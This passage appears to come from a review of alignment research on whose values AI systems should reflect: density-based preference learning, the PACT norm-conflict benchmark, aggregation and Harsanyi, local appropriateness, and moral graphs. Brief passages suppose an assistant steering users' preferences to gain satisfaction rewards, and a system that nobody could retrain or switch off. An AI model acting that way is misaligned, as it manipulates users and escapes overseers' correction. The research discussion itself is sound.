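Most of the improvement over GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, comes from training on the community's own votes. The time a comment was posted then adds 2.8 points, and the 19 attributes add only 1.2. This suggests that votes depend considerably on things other than the community's taste, such as how many people were online. The experiment with planted up-votes showed that they also depend on earlier votes. The drop to 69.3% may mean that communities' tastes change quickly, or that the model had learned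 about passing topics.

Someone who knew the forums would expect most of the weights. Length matters most in r/AskHistorians, where members want thorough answers, and sarcasm matters most in r/MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories of obeying foolish orders to the letter. But the weights are easy to over-interpret. Li and colleagues credit one correct prediction in r/confession to the model's emphasis on empathy and supportiveness, yet the highest scores they list for that example are for stimulation, directness and hedonism. Researchers can invent plausible reasons for a model's choices, just as people do for their own. Li and colleagues warn against treating the attributes as objective truths, and add that up-votes may reflect what is popular locally rather than what is desirable.

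### Learning from what is typical

Many communities have no votes to learn from, and some would be harmed if researchers asked them to rate replies. People in an eating disorder support group, for example, might find it distressing to compare good and bad replies to someone in crisis. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose learning from the replies already posted in such communities. They assume that a community gradually filters out replies it dislikes by ignoring or removing them, so acceptable replies come to resemble one another.

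The method works as follows:

1. Convert the community's posts and the replies to them into embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings are close together.
2. For a new post h, find the k earlier posts closest to it (Gerard and Volkova use 150), and collect the replies to those posts.
3. Score each candidate reply by how densely the collected replies cluster around it.
4. Treat the candidate with the higher score as the preferred one and the other as the rejected one.
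5. Use these artificial pairs to train a chatbot by DPO, as if people had made the choices.

The score in the third step is a kernel density estimate. If x is the embedding of the candidate and x₁, …, x_k are those of the collected replies, then, apart from a constant,

log p(x | h, c) = log [ (1/k) Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) ], where K(x, xⱼ) = exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

Here c is the community, and ‖x − xⱼ‖ is the distance between two embeddings. K is 1 when the embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. How fast it falls depends on σ, which Gerard and Volkova set from the typical distance between replies. Suppose only three replies were collected. A candidate at distances of σ, σ and 2σ from them gets K values of 0.61, 0.61 and 0.14, which average 0.45. A candidate at distances of 2σ, 2σ and 3σ averages 0.09. The first candidate therefore becomes the "preferred" reply, although nobody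 has expressed a preference.

Gerard and Volkova tested the scores on pairs of Reddit comments from seven subreddits where votes showed which comment members preferred. Members preferred the comment with the higher density score in 57% to 72% of pairs, depending on the subreddit. A supervised reward model, trained on people's actual preferences, got 65% to 80% right. The gap was only 2 points in r/askhistorians but 15 in r/askculinary, a cooking forum. Comparing candidates with replies from the whole subreddit, instead of only replies to similar posts, reduced accuracy to between 49% and 68%, which suggests that what makes a good answer varies by topic even within one subreddit.

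However, the pool of replies in this test included both comments that members preferred and comments they had rejected. The score therefore measured how typical a comment was of replies to similar posts, not how close it was to what the community had accepted. Members did tend to prefer typical comments, perhaps because regular members write many of the comments and know what others like.

Gerard and Volkova argue that the scores reflect the community's judgement because they were more accurate where members agreed more strongly (a correlation of 0.48). But a bias towards on-topic comments could produce the same pattern if off-topic comments lose by wide margins. A better test would build one pool from preferred comments and another from rejected ones. If both pools predicted votes equally well, the scores' accuracy would not depend on whether the community had accepted the comments in the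 pool.

A norm in Bicchieri's sense is more than a regularity, and the density score can reveal what members do but not what they think others ought to do. Suppose the people in a support group never mention their weight. They may have a strict rule against it because numbers upset other members, or the subject may just not come up. A reply that mentions weight gets a low score in either case, so the developers cannot tell from the score whether the reply would be harmful or merely unusual.

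Gerard and Volkova then trained chatbots for four communities without preference data. Three were eating-disorder support communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, and the fourth was a Russian-language community on the social network VK that documented a conflict. Three AI models judged which of two chatbots' replies was more relevant and sounded more like the community. The table shows how often they preferred the density-trained chatbot.

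| Community | Against the original model | Against a model shown examples of the community's posts | Against a model trained to imitate the community's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict documentation, VK | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from simply training on the community's text. The density scores add some benefit over plain imitation, but on Reddit the margin of error is 3.1 points, so the true figure could be barely above half.

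It is also uncertain how well these judges' ratings reflect the communities' preferences. On 200 examples, the AI judges agreed with the majority of three human experts 78% of the time, but the experts agreed only moderately with one another (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). An expert on eating disorders may want something different from a reply than the person who wrote the post. A reply can also closely match the way a community's members write without being good for any of them.

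The method can fail badly when no candidate reply resembles what people usually write. In one case, someone had posted about pharmacies that mix their own versions of the weight-loss drug semaglutide. A real member, apparently a doctor, replied that nobody could guarantee these versions were safe. One artificial candidate confusedly asked whether there was a shortage, and the other explained the keto diet. The method scored the keto reply higher. Both candidates were so unlike any real reply that the difference between their scores was meaningless, but the training still treated it as a preference.

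Gerard and Volkova acknowledge other dangers. Members who only read, or who have left, contribute nothing to the data, though a chatbot trained on it may affect them. Moderators and the most active members contribute a great deal, so the method may learn the preferences of whoever has power. It also reproduces harmful norms. If people in a forum congratulate each other on skipping meals, the chatbot will learn to congratulate them too, because that is the typical reply.

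Outsiders could also manipulate the results without voting, by posting the same kind of reply often enough to make it typical. Gerard and Volkova therefore think the method suits stable communities with well-established norms, and that small, divided or fast-changing ones still need explicit human supervision. They would use it to study a community's norms, but not to run a chatbot there without the community's consent and a way for members to object.

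## Whose values an AI system should reflect

A woman notices a mistake in a colleague's sales figures and asks an AI assistant whether to point it out at that afternoon's meeting. She likes frankness and would want someone to tell her if the mistake were hers. But in her office people hint at mistakes or mention them afterwards, and correcting a colleague in front of others looks like an attack. Nobody has written this rule down, and her colleagues could not say exactly how strong a hint may be.

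She may have learned to like frankness in an earlier job where people routinely contradicted each other. If so, both standards come from communities, and the conflict isn't simply between an individual and a group. The assistant still has to advise her, and it might go by her preferences, what most people would prefer, her office's customs, a standard for how assistants should behave, or a deeper account of what she and her colleagues value. Each of these approaches has serious defenders.

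### What models and people do in such conflicts

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces PACT, a benchmark that tests how AI models handle conflicts like hers. Each scenario involves an actor and a second person, whose country sets the norm, and gives the actor a preference that conflicts with it. At a dinner in India, for example, guests should wait for the host, but the actor would like to start while the food is hot. The model has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference. Borah and colleagues took the norms from two existing collections, which cover 75 and 149 countries, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the preferences.

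The six models in the main comparison, most of them small, differed clearly in how often they favored a preference over the norm. Llama-3.1-8B allowed the preference most often, followed by GPT-5.4-mini. Mistral-7B almost always followed the norm, even when both people in the scenario would rather have ignored it, which is hard to defend unless breaking the norm would bother someone else. Developers' choices evidently affect this behavior, since the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant made Llama allow preferences more often and Mistral less often.

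The models allowed preferences about comfort, habit or convenience least often. They allowed preferences about direct communication fairly often, so they might have sided with the woman in the office, depending on the country she worked in. They allowed preferences more often in Western, English-speaking and Latin American countries, and followed the norm more often in much of Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. Country shifted their choices by 7.8%, compared with about 1% for age and 0.7% for gender.

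Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 scenarios. People said what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. People in Brazil and India were more willing to follow the preference themselves than to call it appropriate, while the reverse was true in the United States and South Africa. These gaps were modest, and the country in the scenario predicted people's answers best.

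People agreed with each other least about scenarios set in their own country, perhaps because they know more of the exceptions there or feel freer to break a rule at home than as a guest. The models gave the least leeway to people acting in their own country, so they were strictest about the norms that divided locals most. They also predicted poorly which scenarios would divide people. Borah and colleagues had each model answer as people of different countries, ages and genders, and checked whether its answers varied most where real people disagreed most. The highest correlation between the two was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini.

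PACT allows only two answers, so nobody could choose to speak privately to the colleague before the meeting. It also treats a country as one culture, although two offices on the same street may have opposite customs about criticism. Borah and colleagues do not claim that either answer is correct, so they leave open what the assistant should do.

### The user's own preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and rejects a common view that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. There is still a good argument for this view. The woman knows her colleague and her job, and she will live with the consequences. If her assistant quietly takes the office's side, it is working for the people she may want to resist. Norms also change partly because some people break them, and an assistant that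 talked everyone out of breaking them would make change harder.

One difficulty is that a user's preferences may change, and the assistant may cause the change. If its developer rewards it for keeping her satisfied over many months, it can succeed either by giving her what she wants or by getting her to want something easier to provide.

The assistant could go by what she would want if she were better informed. Perhaps she does not know that people in her office have lost promotions for correcting others in public, and would change her mind if she did. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this covers only changes that come from learning. A year in the office may simply make her value frankness less.

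The assistant could also consider her concern for other people. Suppose speaking up in the meeting is worth 6 to her and a private word is worth 4, while to her colleague they are worth 1 and 5. If she gives his interests a weight of w, speaking up is worth 6 + w and the private word 4 + 5w, so she will prefer the private word if w is more than a half. An assistant might estimate w from her past choices, but those choices would not show whether she cares about him, is afraid of him, or grew up learning that women should not contradict men. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an assistant needs some standard besides preferences to tell which social influences to respect.

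### An aggregate of many people's preferences

Her colleague also has preferences, and so does everyone else in the meeting. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding them all up, which AI researchers have adapted:

1. Each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, so a utility function Uᵢ(x) can represent how good that person finds outcome x.
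2. The AI system's preferences should satisfy those axioms too.
3. If everybody prefers one outcome to another, so should the system.
4. Therefore the system's utility must be a weighted sum of everyone's: U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

The theorem also assumes that everyone shares the same beliefs. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because people who had an equal chance of turning out to be anyone would want the highest average utility.

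Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that when developers pool raters' choices, they are in effect using a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Suppose 55 raters rank speaking up in a meeting first, a private word second and a hint third. The other 45 rank the private word first, the hint second and speaking up third. The private word wins with 55 + 90 = 145 points, against 110 for speaking up. If the developers had left out the hint, speaking up would have won by 55 to 45. Their choice of which replies to compare can therefore decide the result. The count also ignores how strongly raters feel.

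Aggregating people's preferences poses a particular problem with social norms, because people often follow a norm only if others do. Suppose that all twenty people in an office hint at what they mean instead of saying it frankly. Each would rate working there 7 out of 10 if everyone were frank, 5 if everyone hinted, and 2 if they alone were frank. Asked what they will do tomorrow, all twenty choose to hint. An assistant that adds up these answers will help keep the office at 5. Asking people to compare an office where everyone is frank with one where everyone hints would reveal the better arrangement, but only if enough of them could accurately imagine the frank office.

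Majorities can also be wrong about harm to others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of most raters failing to notice antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images. They suggest giving more weight to the views of the people most affected, who often know most about the harm, or sometimes giving them a veto. In the office, that would mean asking people who have had their own mistakes exposed in a meeting.

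A defender of aggregation can reply that any system serving more than one person trades off their interests somehow, and that stating the weights is more honest. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to avoid weighing interests at all. But somebody has to choose the weights, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any developer powerful enough to build a system for all humanity would have an incentive to choose them impartially.

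### Local norms of appropriateness

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2024) argues that it is a mistake to look for values that everyone shares or would share after enough thought. The team, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that societies hold together despite deep disagreement because they have ways of preventing and settling conflict, from courts to the custom of not discussing politics in certain company. They conclude that an AI system should learn what is appropriate in each community where it works. For example, an assistant for comedy writers may swear, but one for a kindergarten should not.

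One theory of how people learn community norms draws on how language models work. It holds that a person decides what to do by answering three questions: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this? A network in the brain answers them by completing patterns, much as a language model predicts the next word, and the person acts on the last answer. The theory does not assume that people start with fixed tastes or rewards. For example, someone who remembers many happy hours of Mongolian folk music concludes that she is the kind of person who likes it, so she chooses it again.

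Other people's approval and disapproval, which Leibo and colleagues call sanctions, enter through memory. In simplified notation, let p(a | m) be the probability that a person does a, given her memories m. Let m′ be the same memories, except that in them somebody disapproved when a person did a. She is sensitive to the sanction if

p(a | m′) < p(a | m).

A sanction can influence an employee even if someone else received it. If she hears at lunch that people are still complaining about someone who corrected the manager last spring, she becomes less likely to correct the manager herself. Leibo and colleagues call a behaviour normative when a pattern of sanctions encourages it and people throughout a society repeat that pattern because of precedent. They treat customs that hold only among people who know each other, as in a small team, as a separate kind of appropriateness.

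Leibo and colleagues also propose different mechanisms for explicit norms, which people can state in standard words, and implicit ones. On this hypothesis, the hippocampus stores an explicit norm, and a person has to recall it and reason from it, like someone playing a card game for the first time. With practice, the norm passes into the connections of the cortex and becomes implicit, so that the wrong action no longer comes to mind. The two kinds can conflict, as on a road with a limit of 65 miles per hour where everyone drives at 75. They expect people to follow the implicit norm in most cases where nobody will punish either choice.

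In an AI system, a rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, works like an explicit norm. Further training alters the network itself and so works like an implicit one. The woman's employer could write "give criticism indirectly" in the prompt, but to learn how indirect to be, the model would probably need examples of criticism that people in the office had welcomed and criticism they had resented.

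The evidence for this picture of the brain is thin. Leibo and colleagues cite patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex who make rude or sexual remarks to strangers but can still follow a rule with effort. They also cite Haidt's work on moral dumbfounding, which later interviews showed to be much less common than he had thought. They grant that a reward-based theory could explain all the same behaviour, but prefer their own because it is simpler. However, a network that can complete any pattern can fit almost any behaviour, so their theory would be hard to prove wrong. They also attribute the vast majority of behaviour to social causes. This seems too strong for tastes, given the genetic influence in the twin studies and the Tsimane' listeners' dislike of rough sounds.

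Leibo and colleagues' practical proposal does not depend on the neuroscience. One company would build a general model and remain responsible for basic safety and legal compliance. Communities and app makers would then adapt their own copies, which would keep learning from how members reacted to the model and to one another. People who disliked one version could move to another. Leibo and colleagues warn that members may leave the work of correcting the model to others, and that hostile users may train it to misbehave, as they did with the chatbot Tay. An extremist network might also tell its version to deny the Holocaust, and the researchers see no single answer to when the company should step in.

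Someone who learns from what people say can also miss compromises, because people usually name the option they think best and seldom rank the rest. If half the office says "tell him straight" and the other half says "let it go", a newcomer learns two extremes, even if everyone's second choice is to speak to him privately. Leibo and colleagues use this pattern to explain how people can become polarised. A model that learned only from such remarks would also miss the compromise, while one that learned from comparisons between pairs of replies could find it.

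The more serious objection, which Leibo and colleagues acknowledge, is that local norms can be bad. People once considered slavery appropriate. In many workplaces today, women do more than their share of the dull tasks that don't lead to promotion, because colleagues expect them to agree to do them. If the office's indirectness keeps junior staff from reporting errors, an assistant that has learned the local norm will help keep them quiet. Employees who dislike the office chatbot also cannot easily move to another community.

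*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) answers the charge of relativism with the image in its title, which comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty. A quilt's patches can differ freely as long as the stitching is sound. Similarly, norms can differ in content while researchers rigorously study how people learn, adapt and settle conflicts. The aim is to keep conflicts from growing large enough to tear a society apart.

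Judging arrangements by their stability works well for manners. But slavery lasted for centuries in some societies, so stability alone does not make an arrangement acceptable. People at the bottom must also be able to object and be heard, and some communities reject that value. A defender of this approach could include that requirement in the rules for how communities live together, but those rules would then no longer be neutral between communities.

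One alternative is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. Leibo and colleagues object that this treats all moral disagreement as some kind of mistake. A defender can answer that the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Critics can reply that the AI's builders would have to decide what counts as agreement, and would judge by the standards of their own culture. This objection is fair, but it also applies to the quilt, since people disagree about which institutions settle conflicts well.

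Relying on sanctions also assumes that they can change the system's behavior. An office can correct a chatbot it can retrain. If a system became so powerful that nobody could retrain it or switch it off, local disapproval would influence it only if its earlier training had given it a lasting tendency to respond to disapproval.

### Standards for the assistant's role

An assistant whose job is to advise the woman well does not have to choose between her taste and the office's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, and that much existing training already works this way. Developers typically ask raters whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would enjoy it. Leibo and colleagues compare such raters to jurors, who apply the law they are given even if they disagree with it.

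Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that does not assume it knows what a person wants, or that what she wants in one setting carries over to another. When options are hard to compare, it helps her understand them without pretending to know which is best. It respects her deeper values as well as her immediate request, and leaves room for those values to change. It also considers other people, so it might try to dissuade someone who wants to do harm out of anger, and refuse to carry out the harm.

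In the office, such an assistant could tell the woman that people there seem to raise mistakes in private, and say how sure it is of that. It could explain how a public correction might hurt her and her colleague, and what might happen if no one mentioned the wrong figures. If she still wanted to speak up, the assistant would help her do so plainly and without humiliating him. This seems better than either answer PACT allows. However, an adviser can leave the choice to her, while an AI agent that writes to the colleague on her behalf has to decide how frank to be.

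Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate the standards for its role, an approach they call contractualist. People who could never agree on how to rank all possible outcomes may still agree that a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. They don't have to be impartially benevolent, because self-interested people can accept rules that benefit all of them.

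However, people also learn from their communities what to expect of an assistant. In a strict hierarchy, they may expect a good assistant never to let the boss look foolish. People with little power may also ask for too little, as Jayamma at the brick kiln might have done in a negotiation over pay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a fair agreement may need more than mutual benefit, and that developers should be able to justify a standard to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

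If people cannot agree, one proposal is to use the norms they would agree to in a hypothetical negotiation. Where a system hardly affects anyone else, each group can run its own, as two companies with different customs could. A hypothetical agreement is less reassuring, because whoever works out what people would have accepted may overestimate their own similarity to those people.

### Structured models of values

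In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that aligning an AI assistant is not enough if the institutions around it pursue other goals. Someone may join a social network because she wants meaningful connection. The platform measures this as daily active users, and investors see it as quarterly revenue. At each step, information about what she valued is lost. They want to jointly align AI systems and institutions with what people value, which they think requires a better way of representing values.

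In their view, preferences are a poor guide to values because an addiction, a passing fad and a lifelong commitment can all produce the same choice. AI developers widely use written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and those in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, but principles can be too vague. "Be helpful", for example, does not settle what to do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. Public consultation does not fix this, and one such exercise produced the principle that the AI should be fun. Edelman and colleagues seem right about the vagueness, since Clifford's group found that models can reach different verdicts from the same list of principles. An instruction to be honest and considerate does not answer the woman's question.

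They propose "thick" models of value instead, which specify what counts as a value and how values relate without specifying which ones people should hold. They compare these models to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they say. A model might count as values only things people care about for their own sake, which would exclude getting rich. It might require a norm to come from a real practice, or to help people cooperate. It might also record when people regard one value as an improvement on another. If honesty and tact conflict, for example, respect for the other person may explain when each should come first.

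The most developed example is moral graph elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and others. A chatbot interviews people about how an AI should answer a hard question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A participant may begin with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". The chatbot then asks what they would pay attention to when choosing an answer, and they may mention whether the girl can talk to trusted people with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one such value to another in that situation. These judgements form a graph that shows which values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

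In the office, such an interview might reveal that the woman and her colleagues care about some of the same things. She may consider whether the error will reach a client, while her colleagues may consider whether a person can correct a mistake without losing face. An assistant that knew both would probably suggest discussing the error privately before the meeting.

However, the method relies on people putting their values into words, which they often cannot do with an implicit norm. Like the students who explained their taste in posters, people interviewed by a chatbot might settle on whatever is easiest to say. The finding that people thought the process was fair does not rule this out. Researchers could check by having some participants choose between replies without an interview, then asking both these and the interviewed participants a month later which replies they would stand by.

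Edelman and colleagues want to distinguish value changes that people would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. Yet the woman, like the magazine editor, would reflect using standards she had learned somewhere. The researchers could reply that some changes correct an identifiable error or omission, as when she realises that she had never considered how junior staff feel in meetings. This reply helps in clear cases. They acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

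### How AI systems change the norms they learn

An assistant that many people use can alter the norms it is supposed to respect. Leibo and colleagues observe that language models already express approval and disapproval by challenging the premises of questions, refusing requests and passing judgement on public figures. A user may take a refusal as a reprimand, and if enough people read the same judgements, their idea of acceptable behaviour may shift. Leibo and colleagues can imagine an artificial teacher that helpfully corrects disruptive children, but they are much less comfortable with a government that orders every chatbot to reprimand impolite adults.

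A model can also influence people by failing to object. Leibo and colleagues retell the story of a man who exchanged racist memes with a friend to shock him, and who came to believe in them within months. A companion chatbot that mirrors its user could have the same effect as the friend. They suggest that such chatbots should represent the norms of the wider society as well as the user's preferences, and should sometimes point out that a remark may hurt others. This qualifies their support for local norms, since a community of two can also develop harmful ones.

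Influence of this kind can mislead developers who learn from users. Suppose an assistant writes 40% of an office's messages, all of them frank. Staff write the rest, and each month the share of their own messages that are frank matches the share among all the messages they read the month before. If 20% were frank before the assistant arrived, then 52% of all messages are frank in its first month (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2). The frank share of the staff's own messages therefore rises to 52% in the second month, 71% in the third and 83% in the fourth. Real people copy less readily, and some would react by becoming more polite. But if the developer then asked staff which style they preferred, it might find strong support for a style its own product had introduced. Chatbots' shared lean towards secular values and self-expression could have a similar effect in many countries at once.

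Edelman and colleagues describe a similar problem within a single conversation. When a user accepts an assistant's suggestion, the developer cannot easily tell whether she already wanted it or merely went along with it, because a record of her choices will show a satisfied user in both cases.

The strongest reason for developers to consider how preferences form, as well as what they are, is that an AI system may shape the preferences of its users. If it does, their satisfaction proves as little as the city's full concert halls did. Developers would need to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to do this. Developers could at least avoid rewarding a system for changes it causes in its users, and tell users when the system is trying to persuade them.

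An employer could also measure the assistant's influence by giving writing suggestions to a random half of its teams for three months and then switching them off. If those staff went back at once to writing like everyone else, they had only been accepting convenient drafts. If they were still blunter than their colleagues a year later, including in letters to friends, the assistant had probably changed what they considered a good way to write.
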